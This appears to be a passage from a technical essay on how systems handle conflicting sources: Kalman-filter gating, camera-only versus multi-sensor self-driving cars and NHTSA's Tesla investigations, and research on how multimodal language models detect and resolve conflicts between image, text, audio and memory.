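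This is the simplest form of suppression, because the gate removes exactly the readings that conflict with the prediction. It works well against brief faults. Suppose a thermometer has read about 20 degrees for hours and then gives a single reading of 30. The gate rejects that reading, the next one is 20 again, and the glitch doesn't affect the estimate.

But suppose someone turns on a furnace and the room really does go to 30 degrees and stay there. The engineer expected the temperature to drift very slowly, and set the filter to add only 0.01 to its prediction variance at each step. With a sensor variance of 1, the prediction variance settles at about 0.105. When the first reading of 30 arrives,

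$$d^2 = \frac{(30-20)^2}{0.105+1} \approx 90.$$

This is ten times the threshold, so the gate rejects a true reading. The prediction stays at 20, the filter adds 0.01 to the prediction variance, and the gate rejects the next reading of 30 too. A reading of 30 can pass only when the prediction variance reaches about 10.1. At 0.01 per step, the gate rejects about 1,000 correct readings first. With one reading a minute, the filter reports 20 degrees for almost 17 hours. Random error would let an unusually low reading through sooner, but the gate would still reject hundreds of correct readings before then.

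If the engineer had instead let the variance grow by 1 at each step, the filter would have rejected nine readings and accepted the tenth, moving its estimate to about 29 degrees. A filter whose variance doesn't grow during rejections might never recover.

The filter fails because its calculated variance is far smaller than its real error. The gate then rejects every reading that could reveal this, so the error goes uncorrected. The prediction comes from the same thermometer's earlier readings and a wrong assumption about how fast rooms warm up, so it isn't the independent evidence it appears to be.

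A simple remedy is to count consecutive rejections. One reading of 30 is probably a glitch, but 20 in a row near 30 suggest that the room has changed. The filter can then widen its variance or restart from the new readings. But a thermometer stuck at 30 would also produce 20 such readings, so software may need a different kind of sensor to tell a stuck thermometer from a warm room.

### Cars that drop radar and lidar

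Carmakers disagree about whether a self-driving car should have more than one kind of sensor. Besides cameras, a car can use radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar, which measures shapes and distances with laser light. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes a nearly two-decade consensus that safe automated driving needed several types of sensor so that each could make up for the others' weaknesses. Tesla broke with that consensus in 2016, reasoning that people drive with eyes and a brain. In mid-2021 it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone.

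Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended relying on cameras alone in August 2025, after Uber's chief executive had spoken in favor of combining cameras, lidar and radar. Musk argued that lidar and radar make cars less safe because "sensor contention" creates ambiguity: "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" (Electrek, 2025). He also claimed that safety improved once Tesla relied on vision alone, Teslarati reports. According to Electrek, Tesla's engineers reportedly tried to persuade Musk to keep radar, and he overruled them.

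Musk's question is fair, as the two thermometers show, but removing one sensor doesn't fix the other. When glare blinds the cameras on a car with no other sensors, the car gets no conflicting readings to reveal the problem. Removing radar also discards more data than a validation gate does. The gate discards a reading only when it conflicts, while a car without radar lacks that reading even in fog, when the cameras may detect nothing.

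The argument for leaving radar out would be much stronger if engineers couldn't model its errors well. The smartwatch software lost 20 percentage points by giving too much weight to messages, and a car that brakes for false radar echoes has a similar problem. Whether Tesla's engineers could model radar's errors well is an empirical question.

Engineers can also decide which source to follow by comparing the harm each mistake could cause. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) distinguishes a miss, where the system treats a dangerous situation as safe, from a ghost, where it treats a safe situation as dangerous. Ghosts can cause harm too, since braking hard for no reason is dangerous when another car is close behind.

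Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1 obstacle in 100, raise a false alarm in 1 safe situation in 100, and make their errors independently. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only 1 in 10,000, but its false alarms almost double. If it brakes only when both report one, false alarms fall to 1 in 10,000, but misses almost double. Adding a third such sensor and braking when at least two report an obstacle cuts both error rates to about 3 in 10,000, which removes most of the dilemma Musk describes.

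The 2017 paper uses this kind of majority rule to make very high safety targets testable. Showing directly that a system makes fewer than one dangerous error per billion hours would mean recording 3.3 million cars for a year. But if three subsystems each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, two will fail together only about 3 times in 10 billion hours. If 1% of one subsystem's failures coincide with another's, that pair will fail together once in 10 million hours, 100 times the target rate. Heavy weather could easily cause such an overlap. An attacker who can fool two sensors at once would also defeat the majority rule.

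Some carmakers keep the sensors separate for this reason. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a BMW system, Personal Pilot L3, that normally plans using fused data from all its sensors. It also checks safety limits against each sensor channel individually, and switches to a safe fallback path if two or more channels show a violation. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes a design in which one subsystem uses only cameras and another uses only radar and lidar, and each builds a full model of the surroundings. With only two subsystems, the design still needs a rule about which error is worse to settle disagreements between them.

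Waymo combines its sensors more closely. In Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, Dmitri Dolgov calls the sensor types complementary, "not backups to each other." Lidar measures shape, cameras capture signs and the color of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog or dust. Much of the time, the sensors measure different things, so they can conflict only where their measurements overlap, such as on whether anything is in the road.

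Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo found visibility far better with all three sensor types than with one or more removed. This is the right kind of comparison, but Waymo's own post gives no figures for it, and Waymo has a commercial interest in the result. Better visibility also doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes.

Dolgov accepts part of Tesla's case, calling cameras alone a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product or for roughly matching human drivers (quoted in Electrek, 2026). But Dolgov objects that, with cameras alone, safety stops improving too early for a driverless car, which must be far safer than a human driver. However, Weißenberg (2026), in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion*, reports that neither camera-only cars nor cars with several sensor types reliably recognize unusual situations.

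### What the US safety regulator has found

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is the kind of driver-assistance product Dolgov had in mind. The human driver has to take over when FSD can't handle a situation, so the car needs to detect when its cameras no longer have a clear view.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating whether it does. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the warning system might have affected three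 of the nine crashes.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically comes before a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

These findings show how a single type of sensor can fail without the system detecting the failure, but not how many of the crashes would have been avoided with radar. Nine crashes without a comparison group also cannot establish whether camera-only cars crash more often overall.

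NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), a separate investigation, examines false alarms, where removing radar might have helped. Drivers of 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars reported "phantom braking", in which the car suddenly slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour on fast roads with nothing ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Complaints to NHTSA began rising in November 2021, a few months after Tesla started dropping radar, and some of Tesla's own data was also consistent with that change.

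This is evidence against the idea that cameras alone ended unnecessary braking, but it isn't conclusive. Publicity also prompted complaints, and Tesla released software updates in early 2022 to address the problem. Reports to NHTSA later fell to 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA found no collisions and closed the case in June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but it did not rule out a defect.

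The best evidence may be in Tesla's files. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2, 2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency described as particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a vision-only system. NHTSA also asked for tests in poor visibility from before and after the 2021 change, and for any comparisons between versions of the system. Tests that ran the same cars through the same glare and fog, with and without radar, would show how often radar detected what the cameras missed and how often it made the car brake unnecessarily.

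## How a system detects that its sources disagree

Software can detect a disagreement between two thermometers by subtracting one reading from the other, but this method doesn't work for comparing a sentence with a photograph, or a document with a model's memory. A rule for suppressing conflicting sources needs another way to find conflicts between sources like these.

Engineers mainly use three methods to detect a conflict between sources. The first is to give the model both sources and ask whether the sources agree, which produces a yes, a no or a sentence. The second is to run the model on each source separately and compare the answers. The third is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and outputs the probability that the sources conflict.

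### Asking the model

Asking a model whether its sources disagree requires no access to its internals, so it works even with models that run only on their developer's servers. In *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, Wu, Kale and Raghunathan (2025) measured how often models mention a conflict. They started with 500 photographs and a question about each, such as "What is the person doing?" GPT-4o then wrote a description of each photograph that supported a different answer. Other versions of the test paired two texts or two images, to compare conflicts within one modality with conflicts across two.

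A second set used invented news stories on 400 topics. In one example, an English article reports that a new technique raised crop yields by about 25%, while a Chinese article gives about 15%. Because the events were fictitious, no model could answer from memory.

The models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, LLaVA-NeXT, Cambrian, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Aya 23. They reported up to about 90% of conflicts within a single modality, but as few as 3% when the evidence was split across modalities. These figures are extremes, and Wu and colleagues put the largest deterioration at 65%. The models caught contradictions between two images about as easily as between two texts, so poor image recognition doesn't explain the difference. They also did about as well with two Chinese articles as with two English ones.

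More direct prompts improved detection overall, but conflicts across modalities or languages remained harder to detect. One prompt told the model to report any conflict it found, and another asked whether the two sources would give the same answer.

Wu and colleagues trace the difference to attention. As a model writes each token (a word or a fragment of one), an attention mechanism gives every earlier token $j$ a weight $w_j$, and the weights add up to 1. Pieces of an image get weights too. Leaving out a final transformation, the result is a weighted sum that splits into one part per source:

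$$a = \sum_{j \in \text{text}} w_j v_j + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} w_j v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the information that token $j$ contributes. If the text contributes much more than the image, the image has little effect on what the model writes next. The researchers found that text contributed more than images in LLaVA-NeXT, and English more than Chinese in Llama 3. They call this attention imbalance.

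To test whether the imbalance causes missed conflicts, the researchers added a constant $\epsilon$ to the attention scores of the neglected source. This multiplies its weights by $e^{\epsilon}$ before the model rescales all the weights to add up to 1. With $\epsilon = 1$, an image that had 10% of the attention would get about 23%. The models then reported up to 43 percentage points more of the conflicts between languages, and 18 points more of those between text and images, so the imbalance seems to be part of the cause. But every pair in these tests conflicted, so the tests didn't measure how often an adjusted model would report a conflict between sources that agree.

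Training can also reduce the imbalance. The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen-2.5-VL on examples that each combined two unrelated requests, one in each language or modality, and required a reply to both. Detection doubled for text and images, although the training examples contained no deliberate conflicts. Training on the same requests separately helped very little. In *CLASH*, Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko (2025) trained models directly on photographs with contradictory captions, which also improved detection substantially.

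Newer models still leave many flaws unmentioned. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 3,146 flawed questions without telling them to look for flaws. Some questions had text that contradicted the image, while others lacked an image or were too vague to answer. On average, the models pointed out the flaw 33.2% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 40% of the time, GPT-5.1 32%, and the Qwen3-VL models 53% to 60%. These figures cover all kinds of flaw, so the rates for contradictions alone could be higher or lower.

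Models that reason before answering often identified the flaw while reasoning but left it out of the answer, so software that reads only the answer would miss it. Some types of contradiction are also harder to detect than others. *CrossCheck-Bench* (2025) found that 13 vision-language models did worse as the task moved from matching what was visible to combining several clues to find a logical contradiction.

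### False claims about film clips

Users can also create a conflict by accident, when a question contains a false claim about the model's visual or audio input. In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 500 film clips, each one to five minutes long, and four questions per clip. In one clip, a man wears a maroon polo shirt. One question mentions the maroon shirt in passing and asks what color dress the woman in the doorway is wearing. A second question is identical except that it calls the shirt blue. The other two questions do the same with a detail of the sound.

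Each question had four possible answers, plus one option for reporting a wrong visual detail and another for a wrong audio detail. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for six of the nine models. When a question has a false premise, the correct choice is the option that reports that type of error.

| Model | True visual premise | True audio premise | False visual premise | False audio premise |
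|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OmniVinci | 75.4 | 71.4 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 69.8 | 66.6 | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.4 | 69.0 | 16.0 | 0.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 56.6 | 54.2 | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6 | 46.6 | 72.8 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 | 53.8 | 94.0 | 48.6 |

Seven of the eight open models, including OLA, Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni and Baichuan-Omni-1.5, rejected at most 16.2% of the false visual premises and 6.6% of the false audio ones. The position of the answer options had some effect. Shuffling them raised Video-SALMONN-2's rejection rate for false audio premises from 0% to 15.9%.

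Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, rejected nearly all the false visual premises, but it also chose the error options too often when the premise was true, and answered only about half of those questions correctly. Qwen3-Omni showed the same pattern. Testing these models only on false claims would make them look much better at detecting conflicts than they are.

The models that answered anyway arguably gave a useful answer, "red", because the color of the man's shirt doesn't affect the color of the woman's dress. But the models also did badly when Nguyen and colleagues asked directly whether the description was true or false. Qwen2.5-Omni called 95.4% of the accurate visual descriptions true but only 5.8% of the inaccurate ones false. When the prompt also asked for a short explanation, the model's answers mostly switched from "true" to "false", so it called 92.2% of the inaccurate descriptions false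 but only 17.6% of the accurate ones true.

The researchers then removed one input at a time to test whether sound interfered with the models' use of the picture, or the picture with their use of sound. Without audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, Video-SALMONN-2 and Baichuan-Omni-1.5 rejected 5 to 6 percentage points more of the false visual premises. Without video, Qwen3-Omni rejected 14.4 points more of the false audio premises. MiniCPM-o 2.6 got worse in both tests, losing 4.4 points on visual premises without audio and 5.8 on audio premises without video. The remaining three open models changed little.

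This gives only limited support for suppression. The conflict was between the question and one modality, and the researchers removed the other modality to test whether this third source interfered. The result depended on the model. Without video, Qwen3-Omni still missed 62% of the false audio premises. More rejections could also mean that a model had become more likely to reject any claim.

### Comparing answers from each source alone

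A system can detect a conflict that the model never mentions by running the model once per source and comparing the answers. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Unraveling Cross-Modality Knowledge Conflicts in Large Vision-Language Models* with InstructBLIP 7B, Qwen2-VL 7B and three sizes of LLaVA. They asked each multiple-choice question twice, once with a photograph of the subject, such as the Sydney Opera House, and once with its name. They measured disagreement only on subjects that the model could name from the photograph, because otherwise a different answer might only mean that the model hadn't recognized the subject.

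On one set of questions, LLaVA 7B gave different answers 41.7% of the time. But it was also much less accurate with photographs than with names, at 58.1% against 78.4%. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtracted this gap:

$$\text{conflict rate} \geq \text{rate of different answers} - \text{accuracy gap}$$

The estimated conflict rate for LLaVA 7B was 21.4%. The larger LLaVA 34B gave different answers only 24.9% of the time, but its accuracy gap was just 4.4 points, so its estimated conflict rate was 20.5%. By this measure, the larger model was better at using photographs but had almost as many conflicts.

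The formula can overstate the number of real conflicts, even though it is meant to give a minimum. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with both photographs and names, and its errors are independent. It will give one right and one wrong answer to 32% of the questions. Because the two accuracies are equal, the formula subtracts nothing and counts all of these as conflicts, even if the photograph and the name both supported the right answer and the model made a mistake with one of them.

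Answers can also differ because one source is irrelevant. If a user asks what a woman in a video is saying, a model that gets only the silent picture has to guess. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CAD*, allow for this by having the model estimate how relevant the audio and video are to the question, $R_A$ and $R_V$. They then calculate a conflict score (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero):

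$$C = \frac{2\min(R_A,R_V)}{R_A+R_V} \times \frac{D_{A,V}+D_F}{2}$$

$D_{A,V}$ is the difference between the predictions from audio alone and video alone. $D_F$ is the difference between the prediction from both together and a weighted mix of the two separate predictions. Each ranges from 0, for identical predictions, to 1. If the audio's relevance is 0.95 and the video's is 0.10, the first fraction is about 0.19, so the score falls by about four fifths.

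A high score can also mean that combining the sources helped. Deng and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Omni 7B 800 questions with audio alone, video alone, and both. The combined input led to a wrong answer in 4.5% of the cases where both separate answers were right, and to a right answer in 8.7% of the cases where both were wrong. In the latter cases, the model may have needed a clue from each source. A system that treated every departure from the separate answers as an error would undo these correct answers. Before changing anything, CAD therefore also checks whether the answers themselves differ, how relevant each source is, and how strongly the model favors each answer.

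Agreement between the answers isn't conclusive either. The same model produces each one, with the same training and the same question, so it can make the same mistake twice. Deng and colleagues warn against treating the answers like readings from independent sensors.

Comparing a document with a model's memory is harder, because nobody can feed in the memory by itself. The nearest equivalent is to ask the question without the document. *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) does this to establish what a model knows before adding conflicting evidence. But a single answer may be a guess. *Task Matters* (2025) counts an answer as part of a model's knowledge only if the model gives it under every rewording of the prompt and rejects the alternative. This stricter test can miss things the model knows less firmly.

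Each comparison also takes extra runs of the model. To save time, *Omni-Woodpecker* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) starts with two of four views (full input, audio only, video only and text only) and runs the other two only when the first two disagree.

### Reading the conflict from activations

A probe needs only one run of the model, but the engineer must have access to its activations and enough labelled examples to train the probe. Nguyen and colleagues trained probes on the eight open models to distinguish true premises from false ones. Their simplest probe calculates

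$$P(\text{false premise}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at one layer of the model when it has read the whole question. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and the function $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers tested each probe on clips that it had not seen in training.

For false visual premises, the accuracy of these probes reached 86% in Qwen2.5-Omni, although the model rejected only 16% of the same premises in its answers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models' main problem is failing to act on the mismatch, rather than failing to register it.

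The 86% is less impressive than it looks, because true premises outnumbered false ones two to one in that test, so a probe that always guessed "true" would score 67%. A classifier given only the question's text, not the film, reached 73%. A language model wrote the questions, and its changes seem to have left clues in the wording.

With equal numbers of true and false premises, the visual probes scored 79% to 83% in seven of the models. The researchers then removed the part of the activations that best predicted a numerical summary of the question's text, and the scores fell to between 77% and 81%, still 3 to 7 points above the text-only classifier. For audio, the corresponding scores were 65% to 70%, below the text-only classifier's 71%, so the evidence that these models register false claims about sound is weak.

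Probes scored almost perfectly at the second layer of the eighth model, Baichuan-Omni-1.5. These scores are hard to attribute to perception because the film was the same for the true and false versions of each question. Even in the other models, the remaining signal might partly reflect how plausible a claim is in general. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and propose changing a detail that the probe should ignore to see whether its output stays the same.

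The researchers also used the signal to adjust the models' answers. Before a model chose among the six options, they raised the scores of the two error options, and raised them more when a probe indicated a false premise. Across the eight models, average rejection of false premises rose from about 11% to 54%, while average accuracy on questions with true premises fell from about 65% to 52%. When the researchers limited the loss on true premises to 3 percentage points, the average of the two accuracies still rose by 9.9 points. The signal is therefore useful, but in seven of the models the adjustment worked by making them readier to reject a premise, not by improving their perception.

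### Conflicts during long reasoning

A conflict in the input may affect a model only at certain points in its chain of thought. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* looked for those points in 7,522 reasoning traces from R1-Onevision 7B, Ocean-R1 7B and Llama-3.2V 11B. GPT-5 divided each trace into short factual claims and labelled those that reflected a conflict between image, text and memory. People checked about a tenth of the labels. Every input contained a conflict, but only 78% to 90% of the traces reflected it, depending on the model.

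Simple probes identified these claims well. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the negative cases, the probes caught 77% to 98% of the positive ones, depending on the model and the type of conflict. The AUC, which is the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, ranged from 93.2% to 98.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

These results came from scoring each claim by its highest-scoring token, after GPT-5 had marked where the claim began and ended. A monitor that reads a trace as the model writes it would not have those boundaries. In a test on individual tokens, the probe missed 46.6% of the tokens in conflict claims and raised false alarms on 11.3% of other tokens. It performed worst on conflicts between an image and the model's memory.

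The researchers also tried three ways to intervene while the model was writing:

- Visual contrastive decoding adjusts the scores for the next token by comparing predictions from the original image with predictions from a distorted one.
- Representation steering shifts the activations in a chosen direction.
- Probe-guided control considers the five likeliest next tokens and favors those that the probe rates as less likely to involve a conflict.

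Probe-guided control worked most consistently. When image and text conflicted, it cut R1-Onevision's conflict rate from 10% to 2%. In a separate check of factual claims, it reduced obvious errors by about 30%. Contrastive decoding, however, raised Llama-3.2V's conflict rate from 3% to 15%. Steering raised R1-Onevision's rate from 15% to 20% when text and memory conflicted. Pushing a model toward the source the benchmark treated as reliable was much easier than pushing it toward the other one. These methods may therefore be ineffective when a designer wants the model to follow a source it usually disregards.

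Probe-guided control chooses words partly because they produce a low probe reading, so a low reading afterwards is weaker evidence that the sources agree.

### When real conflicts are rare

That benchmark is a stress test, so it doesn't measure how often conflicts arise in ordinary use. If conflicts are rare, even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms.

Suppose the smartwatch company checks 10,000 messages from wearers against their motion data, and 100 of them (1%) conflict with it. Its detector catches 90% of the real conflicts, or 90 messages. It also raises a false alarm on 10% of the other 9,900 messages, or 990. Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms, or 8.3%, are real.

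In general, if $p$ is the proportion of cases with a conflict, $r$ the proportion of conflicts the detector catches, and $f$ its false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{conflict} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)}.$$

The same detector gives very different results depending on how common conflicts are:

| Messages that conflict | Real conflicts caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
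| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

The top row describes a test set with equal numbers of conflicting and agreeing cases. When only 1% of cases conflict, the company would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10% to about 0.9%, while still catching 90% of the conflicts, for half the alarms to be real. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but also miss more conflicts.

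Long reasoning makes this worse, because each additional claim is another chance for a false alarm. The traces in the reasoning study contained about 20 labelled claims each. If a detector had an independent 10% chance of raising a false alarm on each claim, it would raise at least one in 88% of 20-claim traces that contained no conflict.

The company could run a second detector with the same error rates on the 1,080 flagged messages. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, it will confirm 81 of the real conflicts and 99 of the false alarms, so 45% of the remaining alarms will be real. But two probes on the same model, or a probe and a direct question to that model, would probably share some errors. A check that uses separate evidence, such as the watch's heart-rate sensor, is more likely to be independent.

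The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does next. If it drops every flagged message, it discards 990 that didn't conflict with the watch. Losing "I'm out for a walk" matters little when the watch already indicates walking, but "I'm on the treadmill" may add something the motion data doesn't show. If the software sends each flagged message to a person, that person has to read 12 messages for every real conflict and may stop reading them carefully.

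## Dropping an input channel in multimodal models

The simplest rule for conflicting input channels is to decide in advance which one overrides the other. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that uses such a rule to infer what a person wants or believes. Each of the paper's 600 questions pairs a video of someone looking for an object in a simulated apartment with a text describing the rooms and the person's actions. In one video, Emily passes a wine glass without picking it up and heads for the kitchen cabinets. The text mentions a cupcake in the microwave. The system has to determine whether Emily more likely wants the cupcake or the wine glass.

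The system converts the video and the text into short facts, such as "the apple is in the fridge", and merges the two lists. When a video fact contradicts a text fact, the system deletes the video fact. It keeps the other video facts, including where Emily is and what she has walked past.

The version built on Llama 2 answered 76.7% of the questions correctly with both text and video, 70.5% with text alone, and 61.2% with video alone, where guessing would give 50%. Dropping the whole video would have lowered accuracy by about 6 points, so deleting single facts made more sense.

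The rule suited this benchmark because GPT-4 wrote the text from the simulator's record of the apartment. This made the text a reliable guide to where things were, while the system had to reconstruct the video facts from images. But a home robot might get a note its owner wrote in the morning and a video from the afternoon, and the same rule would then keep outdated facts from the note and delete current ones from the video.

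### Preferences that models already have

If the designer sets no rule, the model's training determines which channel it follows, and this varies widely between models. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* introduced CLEVR-Conflict, a dataset of images paired with statements that contradict them. LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image in 9.2% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7%. Replacing one model with the other would therefore change which channel a system usually follows, even if the rest of its code stayed the same.

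These preferences don't simply reflect poor eyesight or poor reading. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, built a test called MC² from 2,000 photographs, each with a text that supports a different answer to the same question. They selected items that even weak models could answer from either source alone, and every model they tested got over 95% right that way. They then gave each model both sources and calculated

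$$\text{vision ratio} = \frac{S_{\text{vision}}}{S_{\text{vision}}+S_{\text{text}}},$$

where $S_{\text{vision}}$ and $S_{\text{text}}$ are the proportions of answers that followed the image and the text. They asked each question twice with the options in a different order, and left out answers that changed with the order.

Most of the 20 models favored text. LLaVA-1.5 7B had a vision ratio of 13.4%, while Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 favored the image. Within each of five model families, larger models followed the image more often. Across ten models, those with higher vision ratios did better on ordinary tests of visual understanding (rank correlation 0.964). Models may rely on images more as they get better at interpreting them, which would be reasonable, but the correlation doesn't establish which causes which.

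Which source a given model follows can also depend on the pictures. Hua and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL 7B photographs with false captions and asked what was in the image. It answered correctly for 91.7% of the photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset, but for only 34.5% of those from CIFAR-10, which are just 32 pixels wide. Most of the wrong answers in these experiments came from the source the model wasn't asked about. Testing Qwen only on sharp photographs would therefore give a misleading idea of how it handles blurry ones.

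### An agent that chooses when to fuse

A system could learn which channel to use in each case instead of making a fixed choice. Yu and colleagues built Dual-Path Conflict Resolution (DCR) to do this for emotion recognition. DCR is based on their distinction between benign conflicts, which fusion can resolve, and severe conflicts, which fusion may make worse.

They define severity using an imaginary best possible recognizer, $F^*$, which receives the text, audio and video of a clip:

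$$s^* = \ell\big(F^*(x_T,x_A,x_V),\,y\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct emotion and $\ell$ measures the size of the error. The conflict is benign if $s^*$ is at most a chosen tolerance $\tau$, and severe otherwise.

Nobody has such a recognizer, so Yu and colleagues use human labels instead. In CH-SIMS, a set of Chinese video clips, annotators labelled the words, voice, picture and full clip separately. Yu and colleagues call a clip severe if any single-channel label has the opposite polarity to the full-clip label, such as when the words alone seem positive but the full clip is negative. They call every other clip benign. The 149 severe and 308 benign clips make up the whole test set of 457, so the benign group seems to include clips with no conflict.

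The two definitions are hard to reconcile. The correct label for a clip is the one people gave after seeing and hearing everything, so people could interpret the severe clips by combining all three channels. If the best possible recognizer failed with three channels, we would have no reason to expect it to succeed with one. The argument for dropping a channel must therefore be that current fusion methods are weak. There is evidence that they are, since three earlier systems, MMML, TelME and FacialMMT, averaged about 60% accuracy on the benign clips and 42% on the severe ones.

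### The fusion path

DCR's first path improves the predictions that the agent later chooses from. Text is usually the best single channel for recognizing emotions, but a transcript leaves out tone and timing. So during training, DCR uses its audio and video models as teachers for its text model.

At each moment $t$ in a clip, teacher $n$ assigns a probability to every emotion, which gives a distribution $P_n^t$. The text model produces its own distribution, $P_S^t$. Training reduces the difference between them:

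$$\mathcal{L}_{KL} = \sum_{n \in \{\text{audio},\,\text{video}\}} \sum_t w_t^n \, D_{KL}\big(P_n^t \,\|\, P_S^t\big)$$

$D_{KL}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The weight $w_t^n$ is largest at moments when the teacher's evidence for the correct emotion is strongest, so a brief sneer can count for more than several seconds of a blank face.

Another part of the network combines the three channels using attention. This path ends with four predictions, one from the combined channels and one each from text, audio and video.

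### The agent and its reward

The second path is a small network, which Yu and colleagues call an agent, that picks one of these four predictions. It learns by trial and error, so nobody has to label which channel was misleading in each clip. After each choice, the agent gets a reward that depends on whether the chosen prediction was right and how confident it was:

$$r = \begin{cases} \;\;\,p[y] & \text{if } \hat{y}=y \\ -p[\hat{y}] & \text{if } \hat{y}\neq y \end{cases}$$

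$\hat{y}$ is the predicted emotion, and $p[\cdot]$ is the probability that the chosen path gave to an emotion. If the agent picks the audio prediction, which gives "angry" a probability of 0.9, its reward is 0.9 if the speaker is angry and −0.9 if not. If a wrong prediction had a probability of only 0.4, the reward would be −0.4.

This reward can favor a confident path over a more accurate one. If a path always gives its top answer a probability of $p$ and is right with probability $q$, its expected reward is $qp-(1-q)p = p(2q-1)$. Suppose the audio path has a confidence of 0.9 and is right 60% of the time, while the text path has a confidence of 0.5 and is right 65% of the time. The expected rewards are 0.18 for audio and 0.15 for text, so the agent would learn to choose audio. The reward works best if each path's confidence matches its accuracy.

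The agent examines features from all three channels before it chooses, so a channel it rejects can still affect the choice, as when cheerful words spoken in a bitter voice lead it to pick the audio prediction. DCR therefore differs from a system that switches off the microphone. It also has no separate step for detecting conflict, and it can pick a single channel even when all three agree.

To prepare the agent for missing or noisy inputs, the researchers hid one channel with 20% probability and two with 5% probability during training. They also added small random errors to the features.

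### How well the agent works

DCR beat all three earlier systems on both groups of clips:

| Clips | DCR | FacialMMT | TelME | MMML |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Benign (308) | 72.4% | 58.9% | 61.8% | 59.2% |
| Severe (149) | 50.3% | 44.1% | 41.5% | 40.2% |

DCR was right on about 75 of the severe clips, or half of them, compared with 66 for FacialMMT and 62 for TelME. This is probably better than chance, because the scores seem to involve more than two categories. The scores together imply an accuracy of 65% on the full test set, but Yu and colleagues report 81% for telling positive clips from negative ones.

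DCR improved on TelME by 10.6 points on benign clips and 8.8 points on severe ones. If its main advantage were dropping misleading channels, we would expect a larger gain on the severe clips. Better encoders or fusion could explain much of the improvement.

Ablations, which remove parts of a system to see what each contributes, could distinguish between these explanations. Yu and colleagues ran them on two other datasets, MELD (dialogue from the television series *Friends*) and CMU-MOSEI (clips from YouTube). The table gives accuracy with seven categories.

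| Version | MELD | CMU-MOSEI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text alone | 68.71% | 51.89% |
| Ordinary attention-based fusion | 68.73% | 51.48% |
| With the first path only | 68.93% | 52.13% |
| With the agent only | 69.00% | 53.18% |
| Full DCR | 69.81% | 54.26% |

Ordinary fusion did no better than text alone. The agent helped on both datasets, and helped more when it could choose among the first path's improved predictions. But the whole system gained only 1.1 points over text alone on MELD and 2.4 points on CMU-MOSEI. These datasets also mix all kinds of clips, so running the same versions on the 149 severe clips would show much more directly whether choosing a single channel resolves severe conflicts.

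The agent needs good information to choose well. When the agent lacked the features that describe emotion, DCR's weighted F1 score on MELD, which reflects both missed and falsely detected emotions, fell from 68.84 to 66.11. This was lower than the 67.26 scored by ordinary fusion with no agent.

The agent's choices also only partly matched the labels "benign" and "severe". It chose the fused prediction, which combines all the channels, for 62% of the benign clips and a single channel for the rest. It also chose the fused prediction for 49% of the severe clips, which were supposed to call for dropping a channel. It chose text for 25% of the severe clips, audio for 20%, and video for about 6%. Giving it pairs of channels as extra options, such as audio and video without text, slightly lowered its performance on MELD and CMU-MOSEI.

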